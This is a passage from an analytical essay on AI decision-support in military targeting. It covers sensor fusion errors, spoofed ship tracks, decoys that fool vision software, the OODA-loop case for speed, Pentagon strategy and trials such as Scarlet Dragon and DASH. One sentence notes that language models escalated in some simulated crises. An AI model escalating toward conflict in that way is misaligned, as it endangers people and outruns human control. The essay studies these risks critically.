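Swaps are hard to spot because every later observation can be accurate. The drone is filming the vehicle under the symbol, and the intercepted radio did belong to a launcher, but the launcher is a different vehicle from the one being filmed. Identifiers can also move between objects, as a track number did aboard the American cruiser Vincennes before the ship shot down an airliner in 1988.

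Data about a person is often linked through a phone. *The Takhar attack*, Clark's investigative report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, covers a 2010 strike in which American special forces killed a man named Zabet Amanullah. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan claimed to have killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar province. Clark found that Amanullah was a different man, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001.

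The special forces unit denied the mix-up, according to extracts from her report on the blog emptywheel (2011). It said the technical evidence that the two names belonged to one person was irrefutable, and that it had been targeting the telephones, not a name. Its analysts had never looked into Amanullah's biography, which would have shown them that he was a prominent local figure. The dispute was about who was carrying the phone, and more location data from the same phone could not have settled it.

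A vague description can cause the same kind of error. Before the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, American forces were reportedly looking for a white Toyota Corolla, which is considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads. The Intercept (2021) quotes the general who investigated the strike as saying that they "never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla". If, for illustration, one car in 20 fits such a description, a match multiplies the odds that a car is the right one by 20, but a city with 200,000 cars would still have 10,000 that match.

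### Deception and unfamiliar conditions

An enemy can create misleading reports on purpose. Suppose there is one inflatable decoy for every real launcher, and the vision software labels both as "launcher" equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the chance that a labelled object is real stays at 50% however many photographs the analyst adds. Software that still used the ratio of 4 from tests against lorries would calculate a chance of over 98% after three photographs. These numbers are invented, but any ratio above 1 would produce the same kind of error.

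Unfamiliar terrain or weather can do similar damage without any enemy action. Suppose that in snow, the detector that caught 95% of launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of other objects catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. It now flags 120 launchers and 4,990 other objects, so about 2% of its flags are real instead of 16%, although the boxes on the screen could look exactly the same.

The best public evidence on false data concerns ship positions. In November 2026, a tanker called the Khat Shekan appeared on MarineTraffic and some other tracking platforms. Its signals showed a loaded Iranian supertanker getting past the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. It would have been the first to do so since July. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), the position was very likely fake and the ship may not exist. It had no International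 Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for its working life, and no record of earlier voyages. Several other platforms did not list it.

Electronic interference has distorted the reported positions of real ships too. In March 2026, ships near the Emirati coast falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in the area within 24 hours. Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* describes signals that showed about 120 ships in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, moving at almost 50 knots. An analyst told Rigzone that Gulf states had probably caused this by switching on electronic defences after Iranian attacks. By November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran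 steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

False ship tracks are more dangerous when they are plausible than when they are obviously wrong, such as a track that puts a tanker in the desert. Bjorn Bergman describes many plausible ones in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. He started with nine Swedish naval vessels after the Swedish navy confirmed that their AIS positions in February 2021 were false. He then searched for a pattern shared by their messages and found nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, with suspect tracks over about eleven months.

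Bergman then compared the tracks of 15 of these ships with satellite images taken at the same time. The images always showed the ships at their reported positions when they were broadcasting normally, and never when the pattern indicated a false position. On one radar image, the 100-metre American survey vessel Bruce C. Heezen was missing from its reported position, although two fishing boats about a third of its length were clearly visible nearby. The method worked because a satellite image does not depend on what a ship broadcasts. Another tracking website would have been a much weaker check, since such sites share data with one another.

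False AIS positions could also contribute to a real confrontation. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender leaving Odessa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it still in port. Four days later, the ship actually sailed through waters Russia claims off Crimea, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots.

### When fusion does reduce error

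Engineers who favour fusion can cite the same mathematics. Independent errors rarely all go in the same direction, so combining sources cancels out many of them. In the first example, the detector flagged 1,188 objects. A second detector with the same error rates but a different kind of sensor could check them. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it will confirm about 180 of the 190 launchers and only 10 of the 998 false alarms, raising the share of real targets from 16% to 95%. If it makes the same mistakes, perhaps because both detectors learnt from the same mislabelled pictures, the share stays at 16%.

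Liang, Butler and colleagues (1996), in the NATO research volume *Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Data Fusion, Tracking and Identification Techniques*, give physical reasons why some sensors complement each other. A coating that makes a vehicle give off less heat also makes it reflect more laser light in the same band, so a vehicle hidden from a heat sensor is easier for a laser sensor to detect. Air-to-air missiles compare two infrared bands to tell aircraft from decoys. Disagreement between sensors is also useful, because a fast-moving radar detection that shows no heat may be a countermeasure or a false alarm.

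The gain from combining sources depends on how much of their error they share. *Sheaves are the canonical datastructure for sensor integration* (2016) works through the search for a crashed aircraft, using reports from air traffic control, a field office and radio direction finders. Fusion cut the error by a factor of eight when all the errors were independent and unbiased, but only by a factor of about two when one direction finder was biased. Comparing the sources was still useful, because all the large disagreements involved that direction finder.

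A bias that every source shares is worse, because comparing the sources won't reveal it. Suppose four reports are each typically off by 100 metres, with 80 metres coming from a shared map and 60 from each sensor's own error (independent errors add as squares). Software that averaged the reports and treated their errors as independent would estimate a typical error of 50 metres, but the actual figure would be about 85. Adding more sensors that rely on the same map could not bring it below 80.

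Fusion can also give worse results than using one good sensor. *A Review on Multisensor Data Fusion for Wearable Health Monitoring* (2024) calls this catastrophic fusion and attributes it partly to developers building and testing their models in ideal conditions. In *To Fuse or Not to Fuse* (2023), which tested flying robots with corrupted data, merging all the sensor data gave far larger errors than choosing sensors that agreed with each other.

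The rule for merging data can itself discard the right answer. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a car whose radar placed a cycle 3.9 metres ahead when it was 2.9 metres away. The camera's confidence was low, so the fusion software reported nothing ahead, and the car hit the cycle. Examples from robots and cars don't establish how often such errors happen in a military headquarters, but they show that a system can fail even when one sensor is correct if the software ignores that sensor.

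### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for double counting is to record where each report came from, so that the software can count shared evidence only once. Suppose two analysts have both seen an image with a likelihood ratio of 4. One also has an intercept with a ratio of 2, and the other has a witness report with a ratio of 3. If the starting probability is 10%, multiplying the analysts' combined ratios, 8 and 12, raises it to 91%. Counting the image once raises it to only 73%, but making that correction requires knowing that both analysts used the image.

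*Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) does this for a small network in which the fifth member adds the estimates of the third and fourth, then subtracts those of the first and second, which the third and fourth had already used. If the fifth member never receives the second's estimate, exact correction is impossible. In intelligence work, such links are often missing on purpose, because agencies protect their sources and companies may sell their analysis without the data behind it. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) point out in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that in large networks it also quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor supplied what.

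Covariance intersection is a way to merge estimates when nobody knows how far they depend on each other. Instead of adding the information from both sources in full, it takes a share of each, with the shares adding up to one:

1/combined variance = w/variance A + (1 − w)/variance B

The software usually chooses w to make the combined variance as small as possible. Forsling and colleagues explain that the result never understates the error, whatever the dependence between the two original estimates, as long as neither of those estimates understated its own error. The method therefore does not protect against decoys or a false position reported with a small stated error.

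Covariance intersection also wastes information when the sources are independent. For a single number, such as a position along a road, it keeps the better estimate. Two independent sources with variances of 1 and 4 would justify a combined variance of 0.8, but covariance intersection gives 1. It does better when the sources have different strengths. If one is accurate to 10 metres north to south and 100 metres east to west, and the other is the reverse (invented figures), it gives an error of 14 metres in each direction, compared with 10 for full fusion. *Safe Fusion*, by Gustafsson and Hendeby, presents it as less cautious than ignoring the worse estimate altogether.

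Applying the same caution to the two launcher reports would mean counting only one of them, which puts the chance that the vehicle is a launcher at 31%. If the reports were in fact independent, the chance would be 64%, and an officer relying on the lower figure might pass over the vehicle.

Expiry dates limit the use of old records. *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) describes a fusion interval, the window within which a system accepts data to combine. For a target database, the window could be years. If 3% of sites change use each year and commanders accept a 10% chance that a record is out of date, analysts have to recheck each site about every three and a half years. A hypothetical database of 50,000 sites would then need more than 14,000 checks a year.

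An expiry limit on map data would not have saved the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the map was only two years old and had been wrong from the start. Expiry can also endanger protected places. If a hospital's record lapses and the software removes its symbol, the map no longer shows commanders that a hospital is there.

Software can also display its uncertainty, for example by drawing a wide circle around a doubtful position or showing "launcher 55%, lorry 40%". This takes screen space and time to read, and a precise-looking number can mislead if it is wrong. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* therefore recommends comparing stated uncertainty with actual errors. One way is to divide each squared error by the stated variance. The result should average about 1 for a single quantity such as distance along a road. If the system has merged two copies of the same estimate as if they were independent,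 the average will be about 2, and engineers can see that they have overlooked a dependence. But this only works if someone finds out where the objects really were, including those that nobody struck, and staff in a war seldom have time to check.

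## The argument for deciding faster

The main argument for decision-support systems is that commanders often have little time to recheck a target or wait for a second sensor. The Pentagon usually calls the goal "decision advantage", which Military Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026) describes as making informed decisions "quicker and more accurately than an adversary". Although this description includes accuracy, nearly all the published figures are about speed.

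### Boyd's cycle

Much of the argument comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who taught air combat. He described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers now call the OODA loop. For example, a headquarters observes a rocket launcher when a drone films it. The staff orient when they work out what the vehicle is and why it is there. An officer then decides to attack, a gun fires, and the drone's next pictures start the cycle again. If the launcher's crew fire and leave before the gun fires, they have completed their own cycle first.

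*The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) reproduces many of Boyd's briefing charts and lists the cases that gave Boyd the idea, including the fights between F-86 and MiG-15 jets in the Korean War and the German defeat of France in 1940. Boyd's lesson from air combat was that "he who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

His explanation of why speed works was mostly psychological. If one side changes the situation faster than the other can make sense of it, the slower side bases its decisions on conditions that no longer exist, and its leaders become confused and may panic. One of his examples was the Mongol invasion of Central Asia in 1219–20. The Mongols were outnumbered, but they moved in widely separated columns and used propaganda and terror, so they seemed to be everywhere at once.

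Speed in Boyd's theory is relative and only part of the method. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) quotes a reading of Boyd in which relative tempo and variety of rhythm matter, rather than absolute speed. INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, complained that people often reduce his work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". That slogan leaves out orientation, and a headquarters that has mistaken a lorry for a launcher gains nothing by finishing the other steps sooner.

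### Decisions that cannot wait

Suppose a launcher fires its rockets and drives off at 40 kilometres an hour. If it can drive in any direction, after ten minutes it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After five minutes the circle covers only about 35 square kilometres, so halving the delay cuts the area to search to a quarter.

In PLA Daily (2021), the newspaper of China's armed forces, the Chinese officers Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao advised their own troops to scatter after an attack, before the enemy can complete one OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). They also recommended decoys and camouflage to slow or mislead the enemy's orientation.

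In missile defence, delay can be fatal. Su Tzu-yun, who studies defence strategy at a Taiwanese institute, gave an illustration in UDN's *促進戰場資訊共享 學者籲國軍加戰場*, a news report from November 2026. He said that when staff pass the messages, a radar detection might take 60 seconds to become an order to engage, and that AI might cut this to under 10. He did not cite a test for these times. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 12.5 kilometres in the 50 seconds saved, so a battery with a range of a few tens of kilometres could get two shots instead of one. Su also said that software would keep commanders from making errors caused by fatigue.

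Some defences can already fire without waiting for an order. White (2026), of the US Army War College, lists the Aegis and Phalanx systems on ships and Israel's Iron Dome, which predict where a missile will be. A person decides beforehand when the system may fire.

Delay is a problem even when no missile is on its way, because there are too few analysts to look at every image. If a machine doesn't search the images quickly, often nobody will, so a machine search may be an improvement even if it makes more errors than a careful analyst would.

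### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made its official case in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In this memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

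He mostly asked for faster fielding of software rather than faster approval of strikes. The newest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. But the memo also covers combat. One of its seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network, develops AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and all seven must report their operational cycle times every month. Emil Michael, who runs Pentagon research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

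American supporters of the plan usually have China in mind as the rival. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the United States could plausibly leapfrog China. Beijing can direct civilian technology into its armed forces through state projects and procurement. Washington would struggle to match that, but it could learn faster and be quicker to replace whatever does not work.

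This reasoning suits software whose failures are obvious, but in targeting, staff may never learn that they hit the wrong vehicle. Hegseth's memo also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". Those procedures might reveal, before a strike, that a new model confuses lorries with launchers, though some of them may well be needlessly slow.

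### How Chinese officers write about speed

Chinese officers have used America's wars to make a similar argument. Li Shihua and two co-authors, in the same issue of PLA Daily, gave these lengths for the OODA cycle:

| War | Length of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time |

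They concluded that war was entering an age of "instant kills", in which commanders who rely on experience alone decide too slowly. The table exaggerates the trend, or at least compares different kinds of things. Three days is roughly how long it took in 1991 to plan and fly a day's air strikes, while the last entry describes drones that find and attack a target themselves. The authors gave no source for the figures. They also warned that AI systems are full of "black boxes" with blind spots that people cannot predict.

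Other Chinese writers also fear acting second. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Chinese writers expect AI to speed up the whole cycle, and some think it will increase the advantage of moving first. They also expect each side to corrupt the other's data and algorithms. If they are right, a force that depends on fast software gives its enemy another way to mislead it. Watson (2026) notes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that decision support is central to what Chinese strategists call intelligentized warfare, so the competition involves headquarters as much as robot weapons.

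In October 2026 two Chinese authors wrote about Maven in China Military Online's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*. Relying on foreign press reports, they wrote that the system had screened more than a thousand key targets in Iran and cut the kill chain to minutes. But they thought that it was less accurate under jamming and against camouflage, and that at a high tempo its output could overload commanders and slow them down. They did not identify the tests behind these criticisms. Their article is better evidence of what Chinese officers are learning from Maven than of how well it works.

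China's official position is more cautious. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that humans must keep the primary role in military AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also warned against letting AI influence decisions in war too much, according to the Ministry of National Defense's text of his remarks, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. He was answering a question about American conduct, so his remarks are weak evidence of how Chinese headquarters use AI.

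### The pace of the war with Iran

Supporters of faster decisions now most often cite figures from the war with Iran. Some are counts of targets struck, and others are counts of targets that MSS processed. Nobody has publicly defined "processed", which could mean anything from marking an object on the map to preparing a complete file for a commander.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
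| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | CSIS |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | Targets struck | CSIS, in Newsmax |
| About 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Stanley |
| About 1,000 a day before language models | Targets processed | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| 5,000 a day with language models | Targets processed | Manson, in GZERO Media |

The strike figures are roughly consistent. If forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day, the total leaves about 325 a day for the remaining 37 days, near the bottom of the reported range. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, but does not say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. The number of strikes depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range as well as on the software.

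At 5,000 targets a day, MSS could have processed the campaign's 13,000 targets in less than three days, but the strikes took 38. Something other than processing must have set the pace for most of the war, perhaps munitions, aircraft, validation or a shortage of targets worth hitting. Faster processing would therefore not have produced many more strikes. According to Newsmax, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that cutting a kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. That could be true only if every step got faster, including the ones people do.

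### How the delay moves to validation

In a hypothetical kill chain that lasts an hour, finding and identifying a target takes 40 minutes and validating it takes 20. If software makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 24 minutes, which makes the whole chain two and a half times faster. Making the first part another five times faster saves only about three more minutes. Validation then takes up nearly all the remaining time, so anyone who wants a quicker strike will look to shorten validation next.

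The numbers are harder on the reviewers when there are many targets. Suppose each review takes 30 minutes:

- 1,000 targets a day need 500 hours of review, or about 21 reviewers on duty around the clock.
- 5,000 targets a day need 2,500 hours, or about 104 reviewers.

The first figure alone is about the size of the entire targeting cell of roughly 20 people that an American corps has used in exercises. If a headquarters kept its 21 reviewers while the number of targets rose to 5,000, they could spend six minutes on each target. If they spent 30 minutes on each instead, 4,000 targets would be waiting at the end of the first day, which is four days' work. A mobile launcher at the back of that queue would have moved long before anyone reviewed it.

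None of this measures how much review took place in Iran. Staff prepare many target files before a war, and the first day's list probably came mostly from these. A headquarters also has to validate only the targets it intends to strike. At 300 to 500 strikes a day, half-hour reviews would need between six and eleven people on duty, which a large command could easily provide. But target files prepared before a war can be out of date, and the first day's strikes included the school in Minab.

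Witnesses at a hearing in Congress in September 2026 doubted that people can keep up with AI targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision may lack the information or the time to challenge a recommendation. Her concern is reasonable, but a short review can sometimes be adequate. Two minutes may be enough to confirm that a tank in an empty field is still there, though finding out who is living in a barracks may take more than two hours.

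### Using the saved time for judgment

Supporters reply that a faster system can give people more time to think. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend so much time collecting data that only 3 percent was left for analysis, or 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift. If software halves the time spent collecting data, an analyst with the same number of cases has just over five hours for analysis. This is probably the best argument for MSS, because it doesn't depend on anyone approving strikes more quickly.

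A commander can instead use the time the software saves to get through more cases. If the analyst spends as long thinking about each case as before, the same shift now produces nearly twice as many. A headquarters that reports its cycle time every month has a reason to prefer this to giving the analyst more time to think about each case.

CSIS believes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour or judgment. Manson told GZERO Media that the process is moving so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Neither has published a measurement, such as the minutes analysts spent on each target before and after MSS arrived, which would do much to settle the disagreement.

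Extra time helps only if people know what to look for. A reader who replied to White's article argued that a fused picture improves observation but doesn't do the work of orientation. Someone still has to notice what is missing from the picture and imagine how the plan could fail. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told Military Times that the armed forces are losing this kind of judgment as the generation that fought after 2001 retires. White proposes that commanders pick machine-generated plans at random and have their staffs work out by hand how the data led to them. This would preserve the skill but use up some of the time saved.

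### Escalation and strategic gain

The most serious objection concerns a crisis between two states that both have fast systems. White compares it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and erased roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Most share prices recovered the same day, but a missile strike cannot be reversed. In White's military version, a faulty sensor leads one side's software to predict an attack and respond automatically. The other side's software detects this real attack and responds, and the two countries are fighting before their leaders know there is a crisis.

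Even rare false alarms add up. Suppose, using invented rates, that each side's system has a one in 1,000 chance per day of wrongly detecting an attack. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm on either side is about 6%. If a pause gives people time to check and they catch nine out of ten false alarms, the chance that one gets through falls to about 0.6%.

White's scenario needs software that can act by itself, but MSS leaves the decision to a person, so it could not start such a war alone. Its danger is closer to the one posed by the Chinese writers' belief in moving first. If leaders on both sides think that whoever waits will lose, they may approve a recommendation on evidence they would otherwise question. Language models have also escalated in some simulated crises. But speed could also calm a crisis. If software identifies a radar contact as a flock of birds in one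 minute instead of ten, leaders know nine minutes sooner that they don't need to respond.

A second objection is that fast decisions may win battles without achieving much. Boyd's own list of blitzkrieg campaigns, as Richards reproduces it, has seven German successes and five failures, and Germany lost the war. John Spencer of the Urban Warfare Institute told Military Times that cohesion matters more than the speed of decisions. Iran is a recent example of how hard the gain from speed is to judge. By Harding's account, Iran was still stepping up its jamming of ships more than eight months after American forces struck over 1,000 targets in a day. A slower campaign might have achieved less, and the number of targets struck doesn't show whether it would have.

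### When speed is worth the risk

How sure a commander should be before acting depends on which mistake would be worse. If acting now and not acting at all are the only choices, the standard rule is to act when:

chance that the threat is real > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

Suppose a warship far from any air route detects what may be a missile. If a wasted interceptor is a loss of 1 unit and a hit on the ship is a loss of 99, the crew should fire when the chance that the missile is real is above 1%, and the case for speed is overwhelming. If the contact could be an airliner, as it could for the crew of the Vincennes, firing wrongly might also be a loss of 99, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

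When the target is a barracks that will still be there tomorrow, the commander has time to check again. If killing the wrong people would do 99 times as much harm as a day's delay, it makes sense to keep checking until the chance of being right is above 99%. Faster software is still useful for finding old records and conflicting reports, but there is little reason to hurry the approval. The same goes for a decision to start or widen a war, unless an attack is already under way.

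Moving launchers fall in between. Speed helps most in searching for them and choosing a weapon. Both steps are fairly safe to automate if a person then checks the target, because an error in either need not kill anyone. Sending a drone to take another look is safer still, since a wasted flight uses only fuel and time the drone could have spent looking elsewhere.

White similarly proposes that commanders demand near-certainty from the software in an ambiguous crisis and accept a lower confidence score when defending against fast attacks. This works only if the score is accurate, and counting the same evidence twice can wrongly push it past 99%. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, requires cycle-time metrics for all seven projects, from office software to the kill chain, and sets no separate standard for decisions that can wait.

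## What exercises and military trials have shown

Exercises let staff use decision-support software on realistic tasks where its mistakes don't kill anyone. The American military has run many since 2020, and it has published far more about the software's speed than about its error rate. In the best-known cases, the organisation developing the software also ran the trial and supplied the results.

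### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina that commands several divisions, developed its version of MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters' basement and now takes place three times a year.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises in which soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and shoot. The soldiers start with simple simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets.

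The first target was an inflatable tank in the open. An algorithm found it in commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile unit struck it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in August 2024 that passing the target digitally to the Marines had taken 743 minutes, and that it now took under a minute (Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*).

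That is a large improvement in how quickly information travels, but information about a wrong target would travel just as quickly. In the exercise, software was right to pick out an inflatable tank and send it to a missile crew as a target, but in a war this would be a mistake because inflatable tanks are decoys.

In a summer 2020 test described at the start of a Bloomberg report, the software prompted soldiers to confirm its selection, a decommissioned tank, and sent a message to a rocket launcher only after they had agreed. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces that opening.

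Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the software and asked what annoyed them. This is a good way to improve software, but it makes the exercises a weaker test of it. The version that soldiers judged in one exercise could be out of date by the next, and they had its makers at hand when something went wrong. (Some Palantir engineers also went abroad with the corps, so the help was not entirely artificial.)

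The most encouraging finding about reliance is how soldiers handled bad weather. When conditions changed, some noticed that an algorithm was performing worse and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. People with strong automation bias would have kept accepting the results. But Probasco doesn't count these cases, and the soldiers could react only to failures they noticed.

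A more recent exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, tested whether an artillery brigade could load a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploy it while receiving targeting data through MSS. Success in such a test shows that the data can reach a launcher on the move, but a separate test is needed to check whether the data describe the right target.

### Twenty people against two thousand

According to Probasco, the corps showed in Scarlet Dragon that it needed about 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell that handled fleeting targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff. This is the best-known result from Scarlet Dragon, and CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of what MSS adds to productivity.

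Probasco gives no source for the comparison. She also doesn't say whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or something else, or how many mistakes either group made. She studied how the corps got the software built, and she considered details of its use unsuitable for publication. She and her colleagues interviewed people who had worked on it and watched a development exercise in June 2023, under an agreement with the corps that gave them access to training events and MSS data. The study is a good account of how the software developed, but it is not an independent test.

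Air Force records suggest that the figure of 2,000 covers much more than the targeting cell. *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), the U.S. Air Force's official collection of statistics on the air campaign, puts the staff of the whole air operations centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. The time-sensitive targeting cell inside that centre was a "25-person team", according to Orban's wartime Air Force news story, *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. If Probasco had these groups in mind, the comparison between the two cells is 20 people against 25.

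Most of the other staff in the centre had different jobs, such as planning flights, keeping aircraft apart and organising rescues. The campaign involved about 41,000 flights in 30 days, including refuelling and transport.

But the 25 could not have done the work alone either, because other planners in the centre had to agree before an attack went ahead. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how staff estimated the risk to civilians before each strike and chose weapons to reduce it. If the expected harm was high, the decision could go up to the defence secretary. A fair count for 2003 would therefore include some of these people and fall between 25 and 1,966. A fair count for the corps would also include people outside its cell, such as the companies' engineers.

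A modest version of the claim is believable, given the 2003 workload. In 30 days, the centre directed 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which it defined as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against other mobile or important targets. Twenty people with good software might well manage that total of about 28 missions a day. The corps may have become much more efficient, but the figures do not support a hundredfold gain.

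The claim has grown as others have repeated it. Army Times reported that 20 soldiers had handled "the same workload" as more than 2,000 staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), an experiment on how West Point cadets use machine advice, cites Probasco's study as evidence that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Her study contains no such figure. It may come from dividing 2,000 people by 20, which gives a ratio of staff, not of time.

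Army leaders also hope that MSS will let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. Even if only one person reviews each target, each member of a cell of 20 would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That leaves little time to estimate the danger to civilians, which the staff in 2003 had to do.

The two settings differed as well. Stutz cites American officials who said Iraqi forces put tanks beside mosques and placed missile launchers in residential areas. The public accounts of Scarlet Dragon mention no opponent who hid among civilians, jammed the sensors or used decoys to mislead the software.

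### How often the detectors recognised a tank

The only widely reported accuracy figures for Maven's detectors date from February 2024. According to a summary on Nordot, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

The summary does not give the number of images used in the test or how well the soldiers did in snow, which might have made tanks harder for them to recognise too. It also gives no false alarm rate, so the figures don't show how far to trust a detection.

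Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still find more tanks, because it can search more images. Suppose a region contains 1,000 tanks and analysts have time to search a tenth of the images. If they recognise 84% of the tanks in those images, they will find about 84. Software that recognises 60% but searches every image will find about 600. If analysts then check its detections and recognise 84% of the real tanks among them, they will confirm about 500.

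In this example, a commander may wrongly think the search was complete because the software looked everywhere, even though it missed 400 tanks, or 700 if it snowed. Analysts who check only the detections will not find the missing tanks, but if they also check a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing, they can estimate how many it missed.

These figures are out of date, since computer vision has improved a great deal since early 2024. CSIS writes that MSS's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but it gives no accuracy figure. There seems to be no newer public figure for how often the detectors recognise a tank, in snow or in other conditions. The corps' developers hired a company, MORSE, to test the software continuously, so better figures probably exist inside the programme.

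### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The experiments tested software that recommends what to do about a target or a mission. Crews also did the work without the software, which provided a comparison that Scarlet Dragon lacked.

DASH 2 lasted two weeks in August 2025, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Seven teams of developers took part, six from companies and one from the Air Force. They watched crews work without help, then wrote tools for choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target, which is one step of the kill chain. In the final demonstrations, crews with the tools competed against crews without them.

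In DASH 3, later that year, another seven teams worked with American, British and Canadian operators on a broader task. The tools had to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan for a bomber's route with the refuelling, surveillance and electronic support it would need.

All but one of the results in the table come from two Air Force releases by Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The crews' time in DASH 2 comes from Major General Robert Claude, who gave the figure to reporters (TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

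| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to a known target | Plan a whole course of action |
| Time, software | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time, crews alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Workable plans, software | "On par" with people; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
| Workable plans, crews alone | No figure published | 48% |

#### Speed and the time for checking

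Claude said that the software in DASH 2 produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the crew took 16 minutes to produce three. That is about 0.8 seconds per plan for the software and 320 seconds for the crew, which explains why Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the algorithms were about 400 times faster. But Claude also said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

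This check takes up much of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, whether it came from the software or the crew, the software's ten plans would be ready after about 20 minutes and the crew's three after 22. Checking only three of the software's plans would take about six minutes. The software still helps, by offering more choices or by saving 16 minutes, but the gain is far less than 400-fold.

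The problem gets worse as the number of options rises. Two of the companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At two minutes each, checking the solutions to a single problem would take ten hours. In practice, an officer would look only at the first few, but the Air Force release does not report how well the software ranked its options.

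Most published figures describe the machines' output. A commander would find it more useful to know how long a crew using the software took to reach a plan it was willing to carry out, and how often that plan was sound. The DASH 2 demonstrations compared crews in roughly this way, and an Air Force laboratory collected data on their performance and workload. But the release says only that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre.

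#### The share of workable plans

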